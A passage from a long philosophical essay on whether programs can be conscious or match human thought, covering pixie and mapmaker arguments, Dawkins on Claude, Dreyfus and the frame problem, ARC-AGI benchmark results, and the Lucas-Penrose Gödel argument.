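| 4 | yes | A |

We can label the clock's positions so that 12 and 4 are "A", 1 is "B", and 2 and 3 are "C". Under these labels, the clock has gone through the program's states in the right order, although it has no slot for coins. It even matches the program better than the rock that warms in the sun does, because the clock's gears make each position lead to the next.

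The labels fail for sequences of coins that didn't occur. If nobody had put in a coin before one o'clock, the drinks machine would still have been in state A at one, but the clock would have reached 1 anyway, which we labelled "B". The labels are right for exactly one of the sixteen possible sequences of coins over four hours, while a device that really runs the program has to go through the correct states for all sixteen.

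Chalmers found a loophole in this requirement in 1996, while defending computation against a similar argument by Putnam. Suppose the clock also prints a paper strip that records whether a coin arrived each hour. Every sequence of coins leaves a different strip, so we can write a list that gives the correct state for every possible strip. The list needs 31 entries for an afternoon and more than 33 million for a full day, while the program has only six rules. The clock and strip meet the requirement, even though whoever wrote the list did all the counting. A real program's state has many parts, like the separate cells of a computer's memory, so Chalmers closed the loophole by requiring each part to match a separate part of the device and to affect the others as the program's rules require. Hardly any ordinary object meets this condition for a complicated program, and Searle's wall almost certainly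 doesn't.

### Dancing with pixies

The computer scientist Mark Bishop turned the idea behind the clock into an argument against conscious programs. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) restate it in *From Maps to Metabolism* and trace it to Putnam's 1988 attack on the computational view he had once championed. Suppose a robot feels something because it runs a certain program for an hour. Its inputs during that hour are fixed, so the program goes through one series of states. The states of a clock with enough ticks can be matched to that series, and so can those of a rock or a cloud. If running the program is enough to produce the feeling, all of these have it too, and conscious "pixies" are everywhere. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough to produce feeling.

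The strongest reply, the one about the coins, is that the clock never ran the program, because it would not have followed it if the robot had received something different. Bishop has answered that this makes experience depend on things that don't happen. If someone removed, one at a time, the instructions the robot doesn't use during the hour, it would behave in exactly the same way throughout. If the full robot is conscious and the stripped one isn't, then removing parts that were doing nothing has ended its experience.

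A defender of conscious programs has to accept one of two awkward conclusions. Either the stripped robot still feels, even though it can now only repeat one fixed performance, like a recording, or its experience fades or ends at some point without any change in what it does. The second conclusion is easier to accept than it first appears, because a part makes a physical difference even while it is unused. A bridge that could carry a lorry is stronger than one that couldn't, even on a day with no lorries. But it is less clear that experience is the same kind of property as strength. Bishop's argument therefore raises a difficulty for the claim that programs suffice for consciousness, but it doesn't show that the claim implies that rocks have minds.

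### Maps and mechanisms

Even strict rules for matching physical states to symbols leave some freedom. Bishop and Nasuto describe an electronic part with two inputs and one output, which is 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and zero otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the part computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are. If zero volts means "true", the same part computes "or". Nothing in the part determines which function it computes, though they note that fewer interpretations are possible as circuits get larger.

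Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind builds a general argument on this kind of freedom. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) attacks the view, which Fitz defends, that the right computation would produce consciousness in any material. Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series is a melody under one key, the same melody backwards under another, and a stream of share prices under a third. Somebody, whom Lerchner calls the "mapmaker", has to supply the key. Engineers can build a circuit that settles at 5 volts, but Lerchner argues that only a creature that already has experiences and concepts can make 5 volts a "1". Lerchner concludes that consciousness has to come before computation and can't be a product of it. The paper calls the opposite view the "abstraction fallacy" because it mistakes a description of a process for the process itself.

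Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and that it would switch whatever the symbols stood for. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold, so the same reasoning would imply that pain causes nothing in animals either. Lerchner would reply that in an animal the pain is part of the physical process. His opponents say the same about a computer, and the argument about thresholds doesn't show that they are wrong.

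The main argument depends on what "computation" means. Bishop and Nasuto quote the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai's reply to it: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." Planets moved in ellipses before anybody had the concept of an ellipse. In the same way, people chose to call 5 volts "1", but they didn't choose how the next transistor responds to 5 volts. Someone who thinks consciousness comes from a pattern of causes needs only the transistor's response, not the label. The electronic part that can be described as computing either "and" or "or" has the same pattern of causes under both descriptions.

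The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski had already worked out an account of computation along these lines. They treat computing as something certain mechanisms do, just as pumping is something hearts do. A mechanism computes if its parts are organized so that they transform physical states according to a rule, and if the rest of the mechanism responds to the differences between those states. Piccinini's definition doesn't mention what the states represent. Miłkowski connects a natural mechanism's function with the reason evolution preserved it, so no engineer has to assign the function.

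Experiments on neural networks support the idea that some computational descriptions are better than others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers can show a language model a few words with their opposites, extract the resulting pattern of activity, and insert it while the model processes new words. The model then gives the opposite of each new word, although the text contains no instruction to do so. If "the pattern for opposites" were only a label in a researcher's mind, moving the pattern would not have this effect. The experiment shows that the description corresponds to something the machine uses, though it doesn't show that the model knows what opposites are in Searle's sense.

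Bishop and Nasuto call the mechanistic account a real advance, but deny that it saves the claim that programs can be conscious. Two different machines that perform the same computation share a type, which is an abstraction that somebody has to define. Evolution selects mechanisms that help an animal survive, but it doesn't determine a single computational description of them. Against Kanai, they argue that "the right causal organization" is also a type, so the mapmaker still has to decide which systems belong to it.

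This reply would rule out too much. "Storm" is also a type, and meteorologists have to decide which winds count as one, but a storm has the same effects whatever they decide. Bishop and Nasuto themselves propose that consciousness depends on metabolism, which gives a living thing a stake in what happens to it. "Metabolism" is also a type, covering very different chemical processes in bacteria and whales. Bishop and Nasuto say that each case of consciousness is identical with a particular physical process, but they still have to say which processes qualify, and they do so by describing how those processes are organized. If that is legitimate for metabolism, it is legitimate for computation. They can still claim that metabolism is the right organization and computation the wrong one, but the examples of voltages and melodies don't help to decide that.

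### Same answers, different methods

Functionalists also have a problem, because it is hard to tell from outside which program a mind is running. One child may work out 17 times 6 by adding six seventeens, and another by adding 60 and 42. Both get 102. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level) from the method it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry out the method. The children solve the same problem with different algorithms. A teacher might detect the difference by timing them on 17 times 9, which adds steps only for the first child.

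Centaur is a language model that researchers trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicts them impressively well, but *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that this shows only "weak equivalence", meaning that the model and people agree in what they compute. "Strong equivalence" would require them to compute it by the same method.

Bishop and Nasuto go further and concede that behaviour like a person's establishes equivalence at the algorithmic level, citing the 2026 journal version of the article by Griffiths and colleagues. But in the 2025 preprint, Griffiths and colleagues argue that the way people combine ideas no longer shows which method the mind uses. Psychologists used to infer from it that the mind works with symbols. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and in 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued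 that neural networks of the time couldn't explain why. Networks that nobody built to follow rules for symbols now combine words in this way too. Even with GPT-2, an early language model, about 67 per cent of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences.

Griffiths and colleagues also list clear differences between people and models. A person learns a language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions. But Searle meant his argument to apply to any program, so even a model that used exactly the same methods as people wouldn't have satisfied him. Matching those methods would matter much more to someone who hopes to move a mind into a computer, because the copy must work in the same way as the original.

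### Dawkins talks to Claude

In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins decided that Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, was conscious. Dawkins (2026), in *When Dawkins met Claude*, an essay for UnHerd, described his long conversations with it. Turing had once suggested asking a machine for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. Claude wrote one in a couple of seconds, then others in Scots and Gaelic and in the styles of several poets. Dawkins argued that the longer and harder the questioning a machine survives in Turing's test, the more confident we should be that it is conscious. He accused people who had accepted the test when no machine could pass it of changing the standard, and asked what more it would take to convince them.

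In *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, the mathematician Häggström agrees that Claude passes Turing's test in spirit. But he points out that readers don't usually take Turing's paper to be about consciousness, so people who accepted the test as a measure of intelligence haven't changed their standard.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth answered Dawkins in The Nerve. He argued that because we are conscious and think of ourselves as intelligent, we expect the two to go together, and that fluent language strengthens the impression. Few people suspect that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has feelings, although, like a language model, it consists of algorithms trained on large amounts of data and running on silicon. Seth also suggested that Claude said what it did because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing,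 in which people often describe their inner lives.

This second point weakens Dawkins's case the most. We believe a stranger who describes a toothache partly because we can't think why else a person would say such things. But a language model would probably produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. If a model trained on text with no talk of inner life began to describe one unprompted, that would be much better evidence of consciousness, though removing the subject from trillions of words of training text would be very difficult. Searle went further in 1999 and said that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence of consciousness at all. That claim is too strong unless his argument against programs has already succeeded.

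Seth thinks that programs alone can't produce consciousness. He thinks the brain is more than a computer, and that a simulated mind is no more likely to be conscious than a simulated hurricane is to blow the roof off a house. Dawkins would need an argument to rebut this, and a program that wrote a better sonnet wouldn't provide one. But Seth also needs to argue for an assumption behind his comparison, that consciousness is like wind, which a computer can only simulate, rather than like addition, which a computer can actually do.

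Dawkins also argued from evolution. Gizmodo's *The Father of Memetics Has Become a Meme About AI Psychosis* quotes him asking what consciousness is for if these machines can do so much without it. Seth called this an important question that scientists haven't answered well. But an ability can have more than one source. Feathers help birds fly, even though aeroplanes fly without them. Evolution may have produced intelligent conversation through conscious animals, while engineers produced it another way.

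### A room that can do anything

Searle designed the Chinese room to give perfect answers so that nobody could blame its lack of understanding on a poor program. His argument therefore sets no limit on what machines can do, and it doesn't affect Chalmers's argument for a singularity, which depends only on what machines do. Lerchner accepts this and expects highly capable artificial general intelligence, which he describes as a sophisticated tool that feels nothing.

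Bishop and Nasuto write that computation alone can't reproduce human intelligence in every domain. To reach this conclusion, they add the premise that consciousness has physical effects of its own. They mention several proposals for how it might. In one, by the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles, the mind influences which chance events occur at the junctions between neurons. Bishop and Nasuto say only that such effects are possible. Even if the effects are real, their conclusion doesn't follow, because different causes can have the same effect, just as a motor and a muscle can both lift a crate.

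To establish a limit, they would have to name something people do that only consciousness could bring about. They accept that in many practical settings nobody can tell a language model's work from a competent person's. Kurzweil made a similar assumption in 1999. He said that a good questioner would soon expose a speaker who understood nothing, so he counted a convincing machine as one that understands. Searle never assumed that understanding must show in behaviour, so no new ability in a machine could refute him.

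## Can everyday know-how be put into a program?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took a bigger risk than Searle by naming things he thought computers wouldn't do. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, hired Dreyfus to assess its work on AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. Dreyfus concluded that the programs, developed under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, solved certain kinds of problem but gave no insight into intelligence.

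*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared artificial intelligence research with alchemy. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this early success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat the chess program built by Simon's group in 35 moves. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mostly learned how hard the problem was.

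### Knowing more than one can tell

Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then wrote programs that used similar rules of thumb. One chess player noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, then worked through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. He thought noticing the rook, which he called "zeroing in", was a different activity. A player consciously considers fewer than 100 positions per move, too few to have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus doubted that the player had counted through thousands more unconsciously, because he saw no reason why the player would then switch to counting slowly and consciously.

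Dreyfus borrowed part of his explanation from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called knowledge we can't put into words tacit. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. To stay upright at a given tilt, a cyclist must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve must be a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner much.

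Economists have since applied the idea to markets. Dreyfus used it to explain thinking in general, and held that people recognize faces, follow conversations and spot weak rooks much as they ride bicycles. This doesn't show that a machine can't do these things. The bicycle formula exists even though cyclists don't use it, and an engineer could build it into a robot. Dreyfus still needed a reason to think that most everyday know-how has no such formula.

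### Four assumptions and a knife

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions:

1. The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on/off switches. Neurons do fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but Dreyfus cited evidence that what matters may be how often they fire, which can vary continuously.
2. The psychological assumption is that the mind handles bits of information by following formal rules. The player who notices the rook doesn't seem to be doing that.
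3. The epistemological assumption is that someone could express everything people know as logical relations for a computer to use, even if people's own minds work differently.
4. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation. Dreyfus doubted that even a chair fits this description, because recognizing one involves understanding sitting, tiredness and the place of furniture in human life.

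Marvin Minsky, a leader of AI research at MIT, estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and a million to be very intelligent. He said that anyone who doubted these figures could multiply them by ten. Dreyfus thought the number hardly mattered, because the machine would still have to find the few facts that were relevant at a given moment.

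Suppose a household robot sees a man walking towards a woman with a knife in his hand. Its programmer has given it a rule that anyone approaching with a knife is dangerous. But the couple are in their kitchen with a birthday cake on the table, so the programmer adds an exception for kitchens. The two were also shouting a minute ago, which matters unless they were shouting at a football match on television. Each rule about what is relevant depends on something else that may be relevant, so the programmer needs another rule.

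Dreyfus also gave the example of a knife, which means different things in a home, an operating theatre and a fight. A program can recognize each setting only from features that somebody has already picked out as important. The regress would end if some sights always had the same meaning, as a red spot does for a herring gull chick, which responds to it by feeding. Dreyfus thought adult human life contains no such fixed signals.

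This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that every judgement of relevance follows a stated rule. But people escape the regress because at some point they respond without consulting a rule, and a computer also carries out its lowest-level instructions that way. Dreyfus therefore relied on the further claim that a computer can respond directly only to isolated features, such as a hole in a punched card, and never to a whole scene. That was a fair description of the programs he had studied.

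### The frame problem

John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, ran into a related difficulty when he tried to make programs reason in formal logic about what their actions would do. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes pointed out that such a program needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If a robot moves the cake to the table, it doesn't follow by logic alone that the knife is still in the drawer or that the walls are still white. With 50 possible actions and 100 properties of the room, the programmer might have to write nearly 5,000 statements, each saying that one action leaves one property unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Philosophers later widened the term to cover how anyone knows which beliefs to reconsider after an event without going through all of them.

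McCarthy's answer was to change the logic, because in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. In 1980 he proposed circumscription, which lets a program assume that as little as possible is abnormal and withdraw that assumption if it learns otherwise. He illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Someone might object that the boat could leak, or propose walking across a bridge. Circumscription lets the program assume there is no leak or bridge, since neither is in the puzzle's description.

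In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple story that defeated this approach. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A program that assumes as few abnormal events as possible finds two equally good endings: the gun stays loaded and the victim dies, or the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Logicians have since found ways to rule out the second ending, and they have largely solved the frame problem in its original, technical form. But their methods need someone to supply a list of what each action can affect, and Dreyfus asked how a person in a kitchen manages without such a list.

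### Turing's answer and Papert's

Turing discussed a version of Dreyfus's objection in 1950 under the name "the argument from informality of behaviour". The argument starts from the claim that nobody can write down what a person should do in every circumstance. For example, a driver should stop at a red light and go at a green one, but these rules conflict if a fault makes both lights appear at once. Turing agreed that no set of rules covers everything. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a body does, such as squeaking when pinched. A person without a complete set of rules of conduct may still obey complete laws of behaviour. Failing to find such laws is also weak evidence that they don't exist. Turing had written a short program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to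 predict new answers from the old ones.

Dreyfus accepted that the body obeys physical laws and that a computer could in principle solve the equations that describe a brain. But he said such a computer would be processing information about chemicals, not about knives and cakes, and that no AI researcher was trying to build one. He was right about the research of the time, but his argument does not cover programs that neither contain rules about knives nor simulate the chemistry of a brain.

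Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, was much ruder in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that whenever one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work. For instance, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to search a long list, as if it had to check every entry. If the list is in order, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the item, and repeat, which takes about 20 steps for a million entries. Papert also objected that Dreyfus judged all possible computers by the tiny ones of the 1950s, and that his theory allowed no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

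Papert distrusted introspection too. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina, so the feeling of seeing things whole tells us little about how the brain does it. This weakens Dreyfus's argument from the chess player's report, but not the argument from the regress of rules.

He also found Dreyfus's talk of infinity too vague to assess. In 1965 Dreyfus had described betting on horses, where the result of a race may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No program could list every possibility in advance. But a human gambler who has never heard of the allergy doesn't take it into account either. People can use such a fact once they learn of it, and the question is whether a machine can do the same.

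### How the forecasts turned out

Dreyfus rarely gave dates, but he was specific about which tasks he thought lay beyond the programs he knew.

| Task | What Dreyfus wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | In 1965, no program played even amateur chess; in 1972, the best one seemed to have stopped improving | A program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
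| Reading printed books | In 1965, the goal seemed to be receding at an accelerating rate | Kurzweil introduced a machine that read ordinary print aloud in 1976 |
| Recognizing varied and distorted patterns | In 1972, no kind of program could do it | In 2012 a neural network won a photograph-labelling contest with 15% errors, against 26% for the runner-up |
| Translating language in context | In 1972, no kind of program could do it | Google began using neural networks for translation in 2016 |
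| Chess player helped by a computer | In 1965, would be a formidable opponent | In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters |

Dreyfus was right about Simon's timetable, since a computer beat the world chess champion thirty years later than Simon had predicted. He also protested that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess, and his 1972 book called how far such programs could go an empirical question. But the same book judged further significant progress in AI "extremely unlikely".

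Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. It won mainly by counting out, as Papert's remark about the size of computers suggested it might, so zeroing in was not necessary. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero came closer to Dreyfus's picture of a master. It learned by playing against itself, and it beat a leading conventional program while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with the other program's 70 million. Its neural network picked out the moves worth examining, though nobody had programmed in what makes a move promising.

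### Robots without a model of the world

From the 1980s, some researchers took an approach that Dreyfus might have been expected to like. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT, which had no central model of their surroundings. In a robot called Allen, one layer of circuitry avoided obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look in a drawer doesn't have to deduce that a knife is still there.

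The title of Dreyfus's *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) refers to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people ordinarily deal with a hammer by using it, not by starting from facts about its weight and shape. Dreyfus praised the idea behind Brooks's robots but argued that they still responded only to fixed features that their designers had chosen. They avoided the problem of relevance because the same few things always mattered in their world. He thought that for things to matter to a machine as they do to us, it would need a model of a body like ours, with its needs, pleasures and pains.

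Hubert Dreyfus was less critical of neural networks. In 1972 he had remarked that the brain might be a vast net of randomly connected neurons, which a computer could simulate without using rules of thumb. In a 1988 article, he and his brother Stuart described two rival schools of AI. One modeled intelligence on problem solving and used logic, while the other modeled it on learning and used statistics. The brothers preferred the learning school but doubted that its networks would generalize from examples as people do. They suggested that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain to do that, and perhaps human needs and a humanlike body.

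### Skill that nobody wrote down

Modern neural networks let us test whether everyday know-how can be put into a program. Because they learn from examples, nobody has to write rules about kitchens for them. A network trained on enough pictures and sentences combines everything in a scene at once, so the presence of a cake can change how a knife affects the result. The network needs no separate rule for deciding whether the television is relevant, because an irrelevant television makes very little difference to the result.

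Dreyfus gave the example of the sentence "the idea is in the pen," which is odd but makes sense in a conversation about promising authors. He expected that a machine with rules about which objects fit into playpens and fountain pens would reject the sentence or guess blindly. Today's chatbots interpret it easily, although no programmer gave them a rule about ideas and pens.

Such systems support Dreyfus against the researchers he criticized. Decades of writing rules by hand never produced a program with ordinary common sense, and the programs that came closest acquired their skill from examples, as he said people do. These systems are also evidence against any general limit on computers, because a trained network runs on an ordinary digital machine. Its arithmetic follows exact rules, but those rules are not about knives or pens. A program can therefore contain know-how that nobody could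 have put into it by stating it.

Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that he was arguing only against programming computers with a fully formed adult intelligence, and that whether a "child computer" could acquire that intelligence by learning was a separate question. He doubted that it could, because he saw no reason to think a world organized around human bodies and needs would be accessible to anything without them. Language models have since learned a great deal about that world from human writing.

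### Puzzles nobody has seen before

A defender of Dreyfus can reply that these systems are skilled only where they have had examples, and that people show real know-how when they deal with something new. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test of this ability, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out what change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and then make the same change to a new grid. The organizers keep the scoring puzzles private so that nobody can memorize the answers.

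Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI test for five years. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. In March 2025 the organizers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored about 3% and people averaged 60%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54% by December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85% in February 2026.

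Developers had trained some of these models on published puzzles of the same type, so part of the improvement came from practice. But each hidden puzzle has its own rule, and a system that could only repeat familiar solutions would not score 85%. The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that learned skill always fails on new problems. They are weaker evidence against what Dreyfus said about relevance, because everything relevant to a puzzle is in its grid.

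The third version, released in March 2026, comes closer to his concern. It consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal themselves. People can finish the games, but at launch every leading model scored below 1%, under a scoring system that also penalizes wasted moves. This gap is weak evidence of a permanent one, because scores on ARC-AGI-2 also began near zero, and a machine passed the human average within a year.

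Streets test everyday know-how better than puzzles do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left traffic signals dark across much of San Francisco, a situation close to Turing's example of the faulty traffic light. Waymo's driverless taxis had instructions to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. But the cars also sent requests to human staff to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars stood waiting and blocked the road.

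Dreyfus would have recognized the difficulty. The cars could handle one dark traffic signal, but when signals went dark across the city, the sensible response changed, and waiting for advice was no longer safe or helpful. Waymo could change its software to cope with the next power cut, but Dreyfus would have answered that the next surprise will be something else. People also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, however, so a few such failures don't establish a limit on what machines can do. To establish one, Dreyfus needed a kind of surprise that people can handle but that no amount of further training would prepare a machine for, and he never identified one.

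## Does Gödel's theorem show that mathematicians do more than compute?

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that people can do something in mathematics that no machine ever will, however its builders program or train it. He based his argument on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### A sentence about its own proof

A formal system consists of axioms, which are assumed to be true, and rules for deriving other sentences from them. The rules are so exact that a computer can check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that if a formal system F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a true sentence about whole numbers that F can't prove.

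Gödel constructed this sentence by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every symbol a code number and combined the codes in a formula into one large number. Suppose the symbol 0 has code 1 and the equals sign has code 2. The formula 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 2, 1. If we use these as exponents of the first three primes, we get 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and we can recover the formula by factoring 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. "Number p codes a proof of formula n" then becomes a statement about factors and powers, which we can check in F by calculation, just as we can check that 7 divides 91.

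Gödel also needed a sentence that refers to itself. The philosopher W. V. Quine later showed how to make one in English: "'yields an unprovable sentence when it follows its own quotation' yields an unprovable sentence when it follows its own quotation." This says that putting the quoted phrase after its own quotation gives an unprovable sentence, and doing so gives the same sentence again. In arithmetic, a formula's number takes the place of the quotation. Let diag(n) be the number of the sentence we get by putting n into the blank of formula n. Now take the formula "F has no proof of sentence diag(x)", where x is the blank, and call its number k. Putting k into the blank gives a sentence G, which states that F has no proof of sentence diag(k). Sentence diag(k) is G itself, so G states that F has no proof of G.

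Suppose F proved G. That proof would have a number, and by checking it F could prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, which is what G states, and G is therefore true.

We can formalize this reasoning in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which it can't. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

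### Lucas's challenge

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned the first theorem against the idea that minds are machines:

1. A machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules, so the truths of arithmetic it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine can't produce F's Gödel sentence as a truth.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
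4. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the person's mind, and the same goes for any other machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a new formal system with its own Gödel sentence. The engineer could also program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever, but that instruction is itself a finite rule, so Lucas could find a Gödel sentence for the machine with that rule included. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first commit to one particular machine.

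Lucas conceded that he expected machines to outdo people at many things, including most arithmetic, and he called the question they cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He also allowed that a complicated enough construction might begin to have a mind of its own, though he would no longer call it a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, his argument implies that nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. But somebody could still build one far better than any human at physics, engineering and nearly all of mathematics.

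Turing had answered this kind of argument in 1950. He said that people often make mistakes too, and that someone who finds one machine's error hasn't beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he wasn't holding a contest and only needed to show that a mind differs from each machine proposed as a model of it.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself, using a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody concludes that Lucas lacks a mental power that the rest of us have. Likewise, a second machine with stronger axioms can prove the first machine's Gödel sentence. Being unable to assert a particular sentence about oneself is therefore not evidence of being a machine.

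### Who can see that a machine is consistent?

Lucas's third step works only if a person knows that F is consistent, which Gödel's theorem does not establish. Gödel proved that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove this conditional statement too, so knowing it gives a person no advantage over the machine. Computers can even check Gödel's own reasoning, as Natarajan Shankar showed in 1986 with a computer-checked proof of the first incompleteness theorem.

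For some machines, consistency is extremely hard to establish. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured a strict limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. Suppose a machine uses the ordinary axioms of arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, restated as a claim about whole numbers. Mathematicians have long known that if the hypothesis is false, some finite calculation will show it, and the machine will then prove a contradiction. If the hypothesis is true, so are all the machine's axioms, and it is consistent. Seeing that this machine's Gödel sentence is true was therefore exactly as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody managed for 167 years. If an opponent had proposed this machine in 1961, Lucas couldn't have seen that its Gödel sentence was true.

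Even axioms that look obvious can be inconsistent. Around 1900 Gottlob Frege tried to base arithmetic on the idea that any property defines a set. Bertrand Russell then showed that this idea leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't.

Lucas knew about such failures, and about Putnam's suggestion that people may be inconsistent machines. He answered that an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, including 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people who notice a contradiction give up one of the conflicting beliefs. He therefore treated human inconsistencies as malfunctions and thought it reasonable for people to assert that they are fundamentally consistent. But someone who repairs every contradiction they notice may still hold conflicting beliefs without anyone noticing. Engineers could also build a machine that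 repairs its contradictions.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are questions about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle. If some consistent machine matched everything people can prove, its Gödel sentence would be one of those questions. Gödel believed the mind does surpass machines, but he didn't think his theorem alone proved it.

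### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). According to *Penrose on Minds and Machines* (Tieszen, 2009), Penrose argues there that computation can't fully account for human thinking, even in principle. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he tried to close the gap in Lucas's case. Chalmers found two separate arguments in the later book in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995).

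A sound system proves only truths, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Penrose argued, and Chalmers agreed, that no system we know to be sound can capture all our mathematical reasoning. But our reasoning might be a sound system whose soundness we can't recognise. Penrose tried to rule this out by arguing that mathematicians wouldn't rely on axioms or rules they found doubtful, so they could check the system piece by piece and see that it was sound.

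Chalmers objected that the system may not come as separate axioms and rules. It could be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules that give the same answers, but a single "rule" may be as complicated as the program. For example, an engineer can print out every number in a language model and still not know whether everything it would assert about arithmetic is true.

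Penrose's other argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the system. Suppose that Ada, a mathematician, knows that a formal system F captures all her reasoning. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Ada knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound.
2. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound. Ada therefore knows that F′ is sound, where F′ is F plus the statement "Ada is F".
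3. So Ada knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But Ada's reasoning, together with her knowledge that she is F, amounts to F′. She can therefore prove no more than F′ can, which contradicts step 3.

Penrose concluded that no formal system captures Ada's reasoning. But the argument shows at most that she can't know which system captures it. Chalmers thought even this would be a serious problem for AI, because it would mean that neuroscientists could never discover that a person's reasoning follows a particular program.

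Following a suggestion from Daryl McCullough, Chalmers traced the contradiction to a different assumption, that Ada knows for certain that her reasoning is sound. Let H be the sentence "Ada is not certain of H", which we can build in the same way as a Gödel sentence. If Ada were certain of H, she would notice that she was, and her beliefs would contradict each other. Ada can work this out, and she is certain that her beliefs never contradict each other, so she concludes that she isn't certain of H. That conclusion is H itself, so she is now certain of H and has contradicted herself.

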